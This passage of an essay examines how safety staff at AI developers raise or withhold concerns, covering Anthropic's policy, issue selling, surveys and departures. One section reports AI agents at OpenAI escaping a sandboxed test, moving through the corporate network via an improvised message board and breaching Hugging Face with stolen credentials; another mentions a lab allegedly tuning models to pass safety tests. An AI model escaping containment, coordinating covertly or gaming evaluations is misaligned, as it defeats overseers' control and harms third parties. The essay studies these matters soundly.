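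The change could make dissent easier or harder. GovAI points out that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could force it to pause. An employee who argued that a model had reached one was therefore asking the company to risk a very expensive pause. Under the new rule, she may find it easier to get her colleagues to admit the danger but harder to get them to stop, because she can no longer point to a promise the company made in advance.

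The policy does give her other ways to raise a concern. Staff can report possible violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. Most employees can also read the full risk reports and compare them with what the company tells the public.

### Executives call for a slower race

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind about the pace because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

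Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him within nine hours. An employee who asks for more time can now cite the heads of the leading companies, which makes it harder to call her disloyal.

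But Amodei kept the national version of the race argument. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, or those countries will pull ahead. This is close to the result of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader can use its lead for safety. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favor. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the head of the leading company set the pace.

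Anthropic partly met Sacks's challenge on November 30. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Still, a leading developer has accepted a delay of several weeks without waiting for its rivals, so its employees have a good answer to anyone who says competition rules out a one-week delay.

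### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic began selling shares to the public, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first." It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that benefit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company."

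The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort, and the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). They included Nobel laureates and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who belongs to a movement that wants faster AI development (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). Such a varied group can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved and still disagree about whether the company should slow down. The signatures are also little evidence of whether Anthropic's employees can object, since most of the prominent signatories work elsewhere.

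The accusation that Anthropic quietly weakened its pledges does not fit the February change well, because the company announced the change and explained its reasons. The accusation that it is racing is more serious. In his second essay, published twelve days after the statement, Amodei wrote that the race to the top means setting an example and "does not mean rushing to build safe AI" before others build unsafe AI. He said Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also admitted that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

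Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took this as an admission that Anthropic is racing, which leads others to race as well. He noted that, by Amodei's account, a company can also set an example from second place. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he argued that a company can be the best of the available options and still not be good enough. In the invented figures, for example, the careful developer's leadership carries half the risk of its rival's, but still a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

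## How safety teams compete for attention and computing power

An AI safety team needs staff, executives' time and computing power, which comes from the same chips that train and run the company's products. Other teams want these resources too, so the safety team has to keep asking for them.

### Selling an issue

Management scholars use the term "issue selling" for the work of getting senior leaders to notice an issue and spend time or resources on it. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford set out the idea in a 1993 paper, *Selling Issues to Top Management*. Executives can attend to only a few of the many things that might affect their company, so even an important issue may be overlooked unless an employee lower down makes the case for it. She decides how to describe the issue, when to raise it, whether to bring allies, and whether to speak privately or at a formal meeting. She also risks her credibility,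 because executives who decide that she wasted their time will be less willing to listen to her next issue.

In 2001, Dutton, Ashford and two colleagues published *Moves That Matter*, which drew on 42 middle managers' accounts of 82 successful and unsuccessful attempts to sell an issue at a nonprofit hospital. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*, successful sellers connected their issue to the hospital's goals, broke complicated problems into manageable pieces and introduced them slowly. They had to know who might object, what kind of data top managers used and what already worried those managers. Successful sellers also toned down radical ideas.

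The managers all worked at one hospital and were describing their own past attempts, so the study is better evidence of what they believed worked than of what actually worked. But if they were right about toning down ideas, the consequences for safety work could be serious. For example, the engineer's team might think the company should stop training new models until it can trust its tests, but ask only for two more testers. Executives might agree without ever learning what the team thinks.

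Employees also judge whether the moment is right to raise an issue. In *Reading the wind* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 1997), middle managers most often said that a good setting for doing so was one with a supportive culture and top managers who were willing to listen. *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss*, from University of Michigan News, gives later advice from Ashford and James Detert, including to suggest a specific fix along with any problem. This is sensible for most problems, but researchers don't yet know how to fix some of the most serious ones in AI safety, and an employee who followed the advice strictly would not raise them.

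Experience helps too. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* followed a group at a high-tech manufacturer that spent six years trying to bring environmental concerns into the design of new manufacturing processes. The group gradually built up assets and changed its approach as it learned what worked. A safety team that its company disbands after a year or two has little time to do either.

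### Appealing to the mission

Employees who want management to address a social issue often make a financial case because they expect it to persuade. Mayer, Ashford and colleagues found in *The money or the morals* (2019) that moral language worked better, especially when employees tied it to the organization's own values or mission. Managers seemed to respond because they expected to feel guilty if they refused, not because the argument inspired them.

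The evidence comes from three surveys and an experiment described in the American Psychological Association's *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019). In the first survey, almost half of 141 working adults said they had raised a social issue, such as poverty or the environment, with management. In the other two, which covered 88 and 305 pairs of employees and managers, employees reported how they had argued for an issue, and managers reported how much time, money or attention they had given it. Managers gave more support when employees used moral arguments that fitted the organization's mission. Mayer warned that moral arguments unrelated to the mission might backfire by drawing attention to how little the issue has to do with the organization's main work.

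The experiment contradicted the surveys. The researchers asked 170 people to imagine that they were supervisors at a manufacturing company and that an employee had proposed a green technology. The participants found the economic case more persuasive than the moral one. Mayer suggested that people in an imagined situation may answer according to how they think managers should decide. That's possible, but the surveys may also overstate how well moral arguments work, because employees may save them for managers who already sympathize.

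At an AI developer, a safety engineer can appeal to the mission, but so can other teams competing for the same resources. A product team, for example, can say that a new release brings the benefits of AI to more people and pays for the safety research.

### What ethics staff say about their work

Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Employees in these roles try to make products fairer, safer or more transparent, but they usually lack the authority to change those products.

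Most said that product teams were friendly and glad to help, but that conflict arose when ethics advice threatened a launch date. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would support "our team getting in the way of somebody's product launch." An intern at another company had to look for proof that the harm its platform caused would cost more than preventing it. He never saw evidence that strong, so the company kept pursuing engagement. NASA's managers made a similar demand of the engineers who doubted the Challenger launch.

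Reorganizations made it harder for ethics staff to sell their work because they relied on personal relationships. One intern had three bosses in three months. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), a study of how AI product teams deal with disability, describes a manager who found an expert who could help her team, then lost the contact after a reorganization and layoffs.

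Even people whose job was to raise concerns felt at risk when they did. One told Ali and colleagues that being "very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. Another, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch and saw no protection for himself. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalized groups, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak up.

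Some changed the words they used with product teams. One woman said she very rarely mentioned "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help the teams make a better product. This is moral muteness used to win cooperation, and it may work well until a product is both popular and harmful.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements, so the most worried employees may be missing from the sample. Employees who had no trouble may also have had less reason to take part. But a small check outside the sample suggests that ethics teams were easy to overlook. The researchers wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

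*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. More than 120 mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Many reported that leaders resisted this work when it would cost money or delay a launch, and in some, employees said their colleagues had chosen better-funded work. The review also found progress, including more dedicated roles, mandatory checks and wider use of testing tools. Staff often won support by pointing to regulation, which gives executives a reason to act even if they don't share the moral concern.

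The figure of 120 refers to studies, not companies. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and almost any team will tell an interviewer that it needs more people. Much of the research also concerns fairness or privacy in ordinary products, so it may not apply to teams that study catastrophic risks at frontier developers.

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) studied work closer to the engineer's job. They interviewed 17 people in China who tried to provoke harmful behavior from generative AI systems or worked closely with those who did. The interviewees described resistance and inertia in their organizations, and said that some risks to vulnerable users became visible only after release. More than half had done this work for less than a year, which is little time to earn the credibility that issue selling requires.

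Repeated failure can also wear people down. An interviewee in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) was "tired of bringing up fairness when every meeting ends with KPIs and deadlines" (KPIs are key performance indicators, the numbers a company uses to judge its teams). Someone in this position may soon fall into resigned silence.

Many of these employees describe what Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, calls "ethics suppression." A company keeps its ethics reviews, but they lose their influence on decisions, without anyone necessarily intending it. He based the idea on public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which are poor evidence of how much influence a review had in a meeting.

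### Why sellers leave out their largest concerns

A team that has to protect its credibility may speak up often and still withhold what worries it most. Suppose the head of a safety team wants a rerun of the faulty cyberattack test and enough computing power to study whether models hide their intentions. She values the rerun at 100 points and has a 40 percent chance of getting it. She values the computing power at 300 points but sees only a 5 percent chance that executives will agree to it.

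If she asks only for the rerun, her expected gain is 40 points. Making the larger request as well would add 15 points if a refusal didn't affect her chance of getting the rerun, so she would do better to make both. But suppose that executives who turn down the larger request take her less seriously, which cuts the chance of a rerun from 40 to 20 percent. Her expected gain from making both requests is then 36 points, 15 from the larger request and 21 from the rerun, so she does better by asking only for the rerun.

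Executives now hear about the concern worth 100 points but not the one worth 300. They have no opportunity to learn about the larger concern, so her chance of persuading them stays low.

It's reasonable to choose among concerns, since executives can't consider everything. The problem is that she considered which ones she could win as well as which ones mattered. None of these studies counted the concerns that people dropped because they didn't expect to win, so we don't know how common this is. It does seem to happen, since the hospital managers toned down radical ideas and the ethics worker avoided the word "ethics".

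If a refusal didn't reduce her credibility, making both requests would be worth 55 points, so she would make both. A company could move closer to this by asking safety teams for a written list of concerns they decided not to press. It could also give them a fixed budget, so they don't have to win an argument before each study.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team's goal was to find out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this effort, spread over the four years.

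OpenAI had promised less than 20 percent of all the computing power it would use. If the company had secured 100 units by July 2023, it was promising 20 units over four years, or an average of 5 a year. If it used 500 units in a later year, those 5 would be 1 percent of that year's total. The announcement also said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so it's debatable whether all of the promised computing power was meant for Superalignment.

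The team lasted about ten months. It published research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI funded $10 million in grants for outside researchers. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" (computing power). He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time.

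Fortune reported that month that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that its allocation had never come close to the promised 20 percent. The magazine cited about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work, and their account fits what Leike wrote under his own name. The four years had barely begun, so OpenAI could still have provided most of the computing power later. But a team that has to request chips and is often refused is selling its issue again, which a guaranteed budget should prevent.

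OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer statement, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that OpenAI would delay releases if it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Neither reply gave a figure for the computing power the team had received.

That summer, several US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the pledge. Altman then said the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company." This could be a much larger promise than the original, since it isn't limited to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But it could also leave much less for the kind of research Superalignment was doing, because "safety efforts" might include filtering harmful requests or watching for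 misuse of current products. Without a published breakdown, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept either promise.

Leike's case is better evidence of failed persuasion than of silence. By his account, he argued with the company's leaders for a long time, and they knew what he wanted. His case doesn't show whether less senior members of his team dropped requests they expected to be refused.

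### After Superalignment

OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating its members more deeply into its other research. One reasonable argument for this is that researchers who work alongside product teams can give advice early in a project, when several people told Ali and colleagues that theirs was most welcome. But researchers spread across a company also lose a leader who can ask for resources on their behalf.

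OpenAI later closed two other teams with broad responsibilities. Its AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI disbanded it when its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. A month earlier, the company had created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. That team's job was to help employees and the public understand the company's mission, so it did not replace Superalignment's technical research. OpenAI ended the Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and moved its six or seven members to other parts of the company. Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist. A spokesperson described the change as routine reorganization at a fast-moving company.

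That explanation may be accurate, since technology companies often reorganize, and OpenAI kept other teams that test models and build safeguards. But routine reorganizations also disrupted the work of the ethics staff who were interviewed. Whatever the reason for a reorganization, each new team has to build its own relationships and credibility.

In August 2024, members of Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team wrote that the team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024, nearly doubling in size. They didn't say how fast the rest of the company was growing, so the team's share of the staff could have risen or fallen.

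OpenAI has since spent heavily on one kind of safety work, monitoring. In 2026 it estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. That figure isn't comparable to the 20 percent in the old Superalignment pledge, because monitoring protects work already under way, while the pledge was for research on unsolved problems.

Safety staff have also won delays, most clearly when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but in that case they could cite test results. They cannot do so when they request computing power to study a danger that no test can yet measure.

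## What current staff of AI developers report

Current employees know best what people at AI developers hold back, but nobody has published a representative survey of them. The available evidence consists of private conversations, surveys of volunteers, accounts of one serious incident, and posts by a few employees under their own names.

### What employees told Gladstone in private

In March 2024, the company Gladstone AI published a report that the US State Department had commissioned on the dangers of advanced AI. The company had spoken with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes what some of them said.

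One employee worried about what the report called a "lax approach to safety" at a lab that did not want to slow down. Another feared that their lab, which thought it might soon build a very capable AI, could not stop it from escaping the lab's control. Many technical staff privately considered their lab's security too weak to keep a skilled attacker from stealing its technology. Someone with direct knowledge of one lab believed that it was gaming its safety tests by adjusting models to pass them.

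According to Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, many of these people had thought about going public but expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did. This reason for staying silent differs from fearing dismissal or having given up hope. It may be especially persuasive at a mission-driven company, because employees who think the most important decisions are still to come always have a reason to save their influence.

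The interviews show that such fears existed at some leading labs in 2024, but not how common they were, because the 200 experts included people from outside the labs and Gladstone chose which excerpts to publish. Gladstone also withheld the companies' names, so readers can't tell whether the worst accounts came from one lab or several. An employee who confided in Gladstone may have told her manager the same thing, in which case she was not silent inside the company. None of the four companies immediately responded to Perrigo's request for comment.

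### Surveys of volunteers

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit based in Berlin, has surveyed employees of frontier developers about the obstacles to raising concerns. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in August 2025 in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview. AIWI sent a separate survey link for each company through its own network, then also invited answers publicly. It did not collect names. Koch reported that:

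- 55 percent of respondents worked at companies that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy but did not know it existed or where to find it;
- about half had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something was a serious risk;
- more than 90 percent did not know of any organization that supports whistleblowers;
- none were confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it.

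The engineer with the suspicious transcripts would probably be in the half who doubt their own judgment. In Koch's paraphrase, one respondent found it hard to tell appropriate concerns from inappropriate ones and saw a danger of turning minor issues into major crises.

AIWI's *AI Companies*, a call for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes a respondent who expected using official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically find out if an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. If employees believe this, some may be too afraid to learn about the channels, so a company could not fix the problem just by advertising the policy.

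People in the network of a whistleblower-support group may be unusually worried, and worried people may be more willing to answer a survey. Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 employees have withheld a safety concern. If 30 percent of them answer a survey but only 5 percent of their colleagues do, 60 of the 100 respondents will report withholding a concern, although the true share among employees is 20 percent. Fear could also distort the result in the other direction. If only 5 percent of the silent employees dare to answer, compared with 20 percent of the others, about 6 percent of respondents will report withholding a concern.

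*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a more recent survey by Movchan Agency, in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54 percent said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent mentioned fear of losing equity. The answers about equity suggest that the shares that tie employees to a company make some of them more cautious.

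However, the 82 percent covers concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so it includes people who kept quiet about an exaggerated product claim. It is also close to the 85 percent that Milliken and colleagues found in their interviews with employees in ordinary industries. Although the two studies asked different questions of different people, the similarity is a reason not to treat the AI figure as evidence that staff at AI companies are unusually silent. The percentages also don't show whether the respondents resemble the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

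Much larger surveys cover researchers' opinions about AI, but not whether they voice those opinions at work. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers on their attitudes to a variety of issues. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher who holds that opinion may not work at a frontier developer, and one who does may have already told all their colleagues.

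AIWI is running a new survey with Coventry University, open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI says the survey will cover barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns, and won't rank the companies. Researchers at the University of Manchester who studied barriers to ethical action among AI engineers also plan a larger survey.

The Institute for Classical Dialogue recruited junior staff for a survey on rank and self-censorship through the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI safety. It wanted people from safety and testing organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, so the results would not describe the AI developers themselves. The invitation contains no findings. In it, the institute called silence in such organizations a "systemic failure mode", which could influence who took part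 and what they said.

Companies can make this research harder. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees about support for internal whistleblowing channels.

### What OpenAI staff saw before the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives a rare view of how staff at a frontier developer responded to a real warning. OpenAI was testing its models in an environment without direct internet access. According to Fortune (2026), the models used a previously unknown flaw to escape, then hacked through OpenAI's corporate network until they reached the internet. They used stolen credentials and other flaws to access Hugging Face's internal data.

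OpenAI later published a technical account of the incident. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27. Staff traced it to AI agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent use the message board and agents reach the internet without permission.

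People at OpenAI had noticed the behavior, and monitoring software had raised an alarm, weeks before the break-in. It's less clear why this wasn't enough. The team that first saw the message board may not have told the people on call in June, or may have failed to convince them. The on-call staff may have thought the behavior was harmless, or hesitated to interrupt colleagues' work over something they couldn't prove was dangerous. Only that hesitation would involve the kind of pressure that keeps employees quiet. OpenAI's account is more credible because it included facts that embarrassed the company, but an incident timeline can't include doubts that employees never voiced.

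Some evidence suggests that OpenAI sincerely misjudged the risk. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, admitted the company had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. It adds that OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed this risk in July. If staff shared the mistaken view, a promise not to punish objections would have made little difference in June.

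OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule addresses this problem directly. Under it, staff should pause unless they can prove an alert is false. The June alert was real, so the people on call would have had to stop the test even if they thought it was safe.

### Staff who speak under their own names

Some employees speak publicly. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic prompted a series of posts from people still working at the leading AI developers.

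Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about what the company's staff believed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Nolan reports that Marks also said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them towards better behavior.

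The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes a September 10 post in which OpenAI researcher Mikita Balesni gave the same estimate, a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction. A day later, Tomek Korbak, also an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does," and said he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

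OpenAI dismissed both men and a colleague, Jasmine Wang, about three weeks later. Its stated reason, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), was that they had mishandled information, not that they had been outspoken. Korbak, Wang and Balesni still wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until their dismissal staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly." People in a dispute with a former employer have little reason to flatter it, so this is fairly good evidence that at least some OpenAI safety staff felt free to object. But the three had a reason to emphasize the contrast, because they were arguing that the company's culture was changing and that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

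These posts show that some employees of AI developers are willing to criticize their companies, but the posts are weaker evidence about junior staff. Hubinger and Marks both lead teams, and the experiments on workplace objectors suggest that colleagues welcome criticism more readily from people of high rank, so a new engineer on either team might not be received as well.

### Warning the public and objecting to a decision

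An employee can say that AI might kill everyone without objecting to anything her company plans to do. If she accepts the race argument, a high estimate of the danger can even be a reason to support the company's strategy.

The engineer's objection is different because it concerns Thursday's launch, a test that a colleague wrote, and a result that her manager has already reported to the executives. If she is right, someone has to admit a mistake or delay a product. She could post a frightening estimate of extinction risk and still not mention the forty aborted runs. This is plausible because, as described earlier, voice and silence are only weakly related.

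Some of the September posts went beyond general warnings. Hubinger criticized Anthropic's lack of a plan, and Korbak criticized much of OpenAI's conduct, though neither man named a particular launch or test. Employees usually can't discuss confidential decisions in public, so the lack of detail isn't evidence that they were vague at work. Both may have objected to many specific decisions in internal meetings.

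Public warnings could also make internal objections easier. An engineer who has read Hubinger's post knows that a senior colleague takes the danger seriously and might support her, and in Asch's experiments a single ally sharply reduced conformity. But executives who see their staff speaking freely about extinction may conclude that nobody is withholding lesser concerns. A record of specific objections and what happened to them, such as the concerns researchers raised before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, would be better evidence of internal openness than public warnings.

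### What a sound survey would need

Outsiders should run the survey, since employees who distrust their company's reporting channels have little reason to trust its questionnaire. The company would still have to provide a staff list, so that researchers could choose people at random instead of waiting for volunteers. The researchers would also need a high response rate, because random selection doesn't help much if the most frightened employees don't respond.

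Anonymity is hard to protect on a team of only six people. AIWI lets survey respondents skip any question, including the one about their employer, which protects them but makes it harder to compare companies. To keep out impostors without identifying anyone, it asks about details that only insiders would know and looks for suspicious patterns in how people complete the survey. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on its recruitment page but also says there that it monitors metadata on survey completion. A cautious employee who notices this contradiction might decide not to take the survey.

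One established technique gives respondents more protection. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails. Nobody who sees a "yes" can tell what it means, but researchers can still estimate the total. If 60 percent say yes when asked whether they have withheld a concern, about 50 points come from the coin, and the other 10 come from the half of respondents who answered honestly. This means about 20 percent have withheld a concern. With 400 randomly chosen respondents, however, the technique raises the margin of error from about 4 percentage points to about 10.

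The questions should be about particular events, because "do you feel safe speaking up?" can't reveal whether anyone withheld a warning. A useful set might be:

1. In the past three months, did you have a concern about a safety test, a safeguard or a launch?
2. Did you tell someone who could act on it?
3. If not, what stopped you, and did anyone else know about the problem?
4. If you did, what happened to the concern, and what happened to you?

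The first question separates employees who kept quiet from employees who had nothing to report. The last would help a company tell whether employees kept quiet because they were afraid or because they thought speaking up would change nothing. Researchers could repeat the questions before and after major launches, when the pressure to keep quiet may be greatest.

Researchers should also ask engineers at banks, hospitals and ordinary software companies the same questions. If 30 percent of staff at an AI developer and 30 percent of comparable bank engineers had withheld a safety concern, the mission would be a poor explanation for the silence. If the developer's figure were twice the bank's, researchers would still have to check whether its staff had more concerns to raise.

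Even a well-designed survey depends on respondents' memory and honesty, so companies should also publish figures from their internal reporting channels. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54 percent of about 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases. None of the six AI developers that AIWI rated did so. The survey would help outsiders interpret such figures, since a low number of reports is ambiguous on its own.

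## Departures from AI developers as exit and voice

Several researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 and explained their reasons in public. The standard framework for such departures comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which compares leaving an organization (exit) with trying to change it from inside (voice).

### How exit and voice work together

Hirschman asked how the managers of a company, a political party or a state find out that it is getting worse. Some customers or members leave, which he called exit. Others complain or campaign for change, which he called voice. Managers who see people leaving learn that something is wrong, but not what. They can learn more from complaints, but complaining takes more effort than leaving, and complaints are easier to ignore.

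Hirschman describes loyalty as an attachment that makes people slower to leave. A loyal engineer who finds a broken safety test stays for a while, which gives the company time to correct its mistake, and she has a reason to object if she thinks she can get the test fixed. Hirschman thought that people who had given up a lot to join might at first refuse to notice a decline, because noticing would mean admitting that their sacrifice had been wasted. Once they did notice, they might fight harder than anyone else. An engineer who took a large pay cut to work on AI safety might behave this way.

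Managers also listen more carefully to someone who might leave. This limits the value of loyalty, since an employee who would never quit cannot credibly threaten to. Thompson suspected that zoo managers paid devoted keepers less for this reason. AI developers know that their leading researchers are much harder to replace. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman resigned, and he was chief executive again within days. One engineer worried about a test has far less power than nearly an entire staff defending its boss.

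### When the most worried people leave first

Hirschman began by asking why competition from trucks had not forced the badly performing Nigerian railways to improve. Trucks competed with them even for peanuts that had to travel hundreds of miles to the coast. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks, so the railway managers lost the people most likely to complain. The managers could afford to lose the revenue because the government would cover the deficit.

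When the employees most concerned about safety leave, a team can become less likely to object to a bad launch, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose ten employees have levels of concern about safety from 1 to 10, averaging 5.5. If the three most concerned leave, the average falls to 4. Suppose also that each person independently has a 3 percent chance of objecting to a bad launch for every point of concern. The chance that at least one person objects is then about 84 percent with all ten present and about 60 percent with the remaining seven.

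The most concerned employees leave only if they have somewhere better to go. Someone who thinks her company is the most careful developer may stay because every alternative looks worse. If many people in the industry think Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, we would expect worried employees to move from OpenAI to Anthropic more often than the reverse. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. They may have moved for the pay or the work, though, and the estimate doesn't separate safety staff from other engineers.

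Nolan quotes Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," while he thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well. This is one person's impression, and the two companies may have hired different sorts of people in the first place.

### When leaving doesn't escape the harm

A customer who switches from a bad railway to trucking no longer suffers from its poor service. Hirschman contrasted this case with organizations whose failures harm everyone, including people who have left. An official who resigns from a government heading for war still has to live through the war. If her departure makes the government more reckless, she may be worse off for having left.

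The danger an organization poses can be a reason to stay in it. Hirschman saw a trap in this reasoning. The worse the organization becomes, the more a member believes she has to stay to prevent a disaster, and the harder it is for her to leave. But he also thought that a government on a dangerous course needed some officials who were too timid to resign, because they would still have influence when a crisis came.

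Hirschman's example was the Vietnam War. Several officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration doubted the war, but none of the senior ones resigned in public protest. Hirschman drew on a 1968 article by James Thomson, a former official, on how the administration made its doubters harmless. Johnson reportedly greeted one of them, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Another, Undersecretary of State George Ball, argued against escalation, and his colleagues came to treat him as the house devil's advocate. This let Ball feel that he had done his duty and his colleagues feel that they had heard the other side.

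Hirschman added that colleagues can discount a dissenter once they can predict what he will say. By accepting the role, the dissenter also gives up his strongest source of influence, the threat to resign in protest. Ball left in 1966 without protesting publicly. His dissent had been sincere, but Nemeth's experiments suggest that an argument does less to open people's minds when they think the speaker is playing a part.

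Thomson's "effectiveness trap" is the belief that an official should keep quiet now to preserve his influence for later. The AI employees who told Gladstone in 2024 that they would lose their influence if they went public reasoned in much the same way. They may have been right, since some of the decisions they were waiting for came later, such as whether to release a model that can attack well-protected systems.

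If a company's failures could harm everyone, a quiet exit accomplishes little. The person who leaves is still exposed to the danger, the managers don't learn why she left, and her colleagues lose an ally. Hirschman therefore thought that someone leaving such an organization should keep criticizing it from outside.

### Leaving to build a rival

In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with several colleagues to start a new project, which became Anthropic.

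Amodei later said that he and the colleagues who left with him had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to develop AI. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied the common belief that they had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to carry out your own with people you trust. By this account, they had tried voice and found it too slow. There was no public quarrel when they left, and OpenAI thanked Amodei and said it looked forward to working with the new project.

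Leaving for a rival puts pressure on a company in a way that publishing an essay can't, because the rival can win its customers and recruits. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on this pressure. But OpenAI lost several of the people most likely to object to its later decisions, and the industry gained another competitor, which can make all developers less careful. Nobody can know what OpenAI would have done if they had stayed. Jan Leike also left for a rival, joining Anthropic in 2024 after publicly criticizing OpenAI.

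### Leaving on good terms

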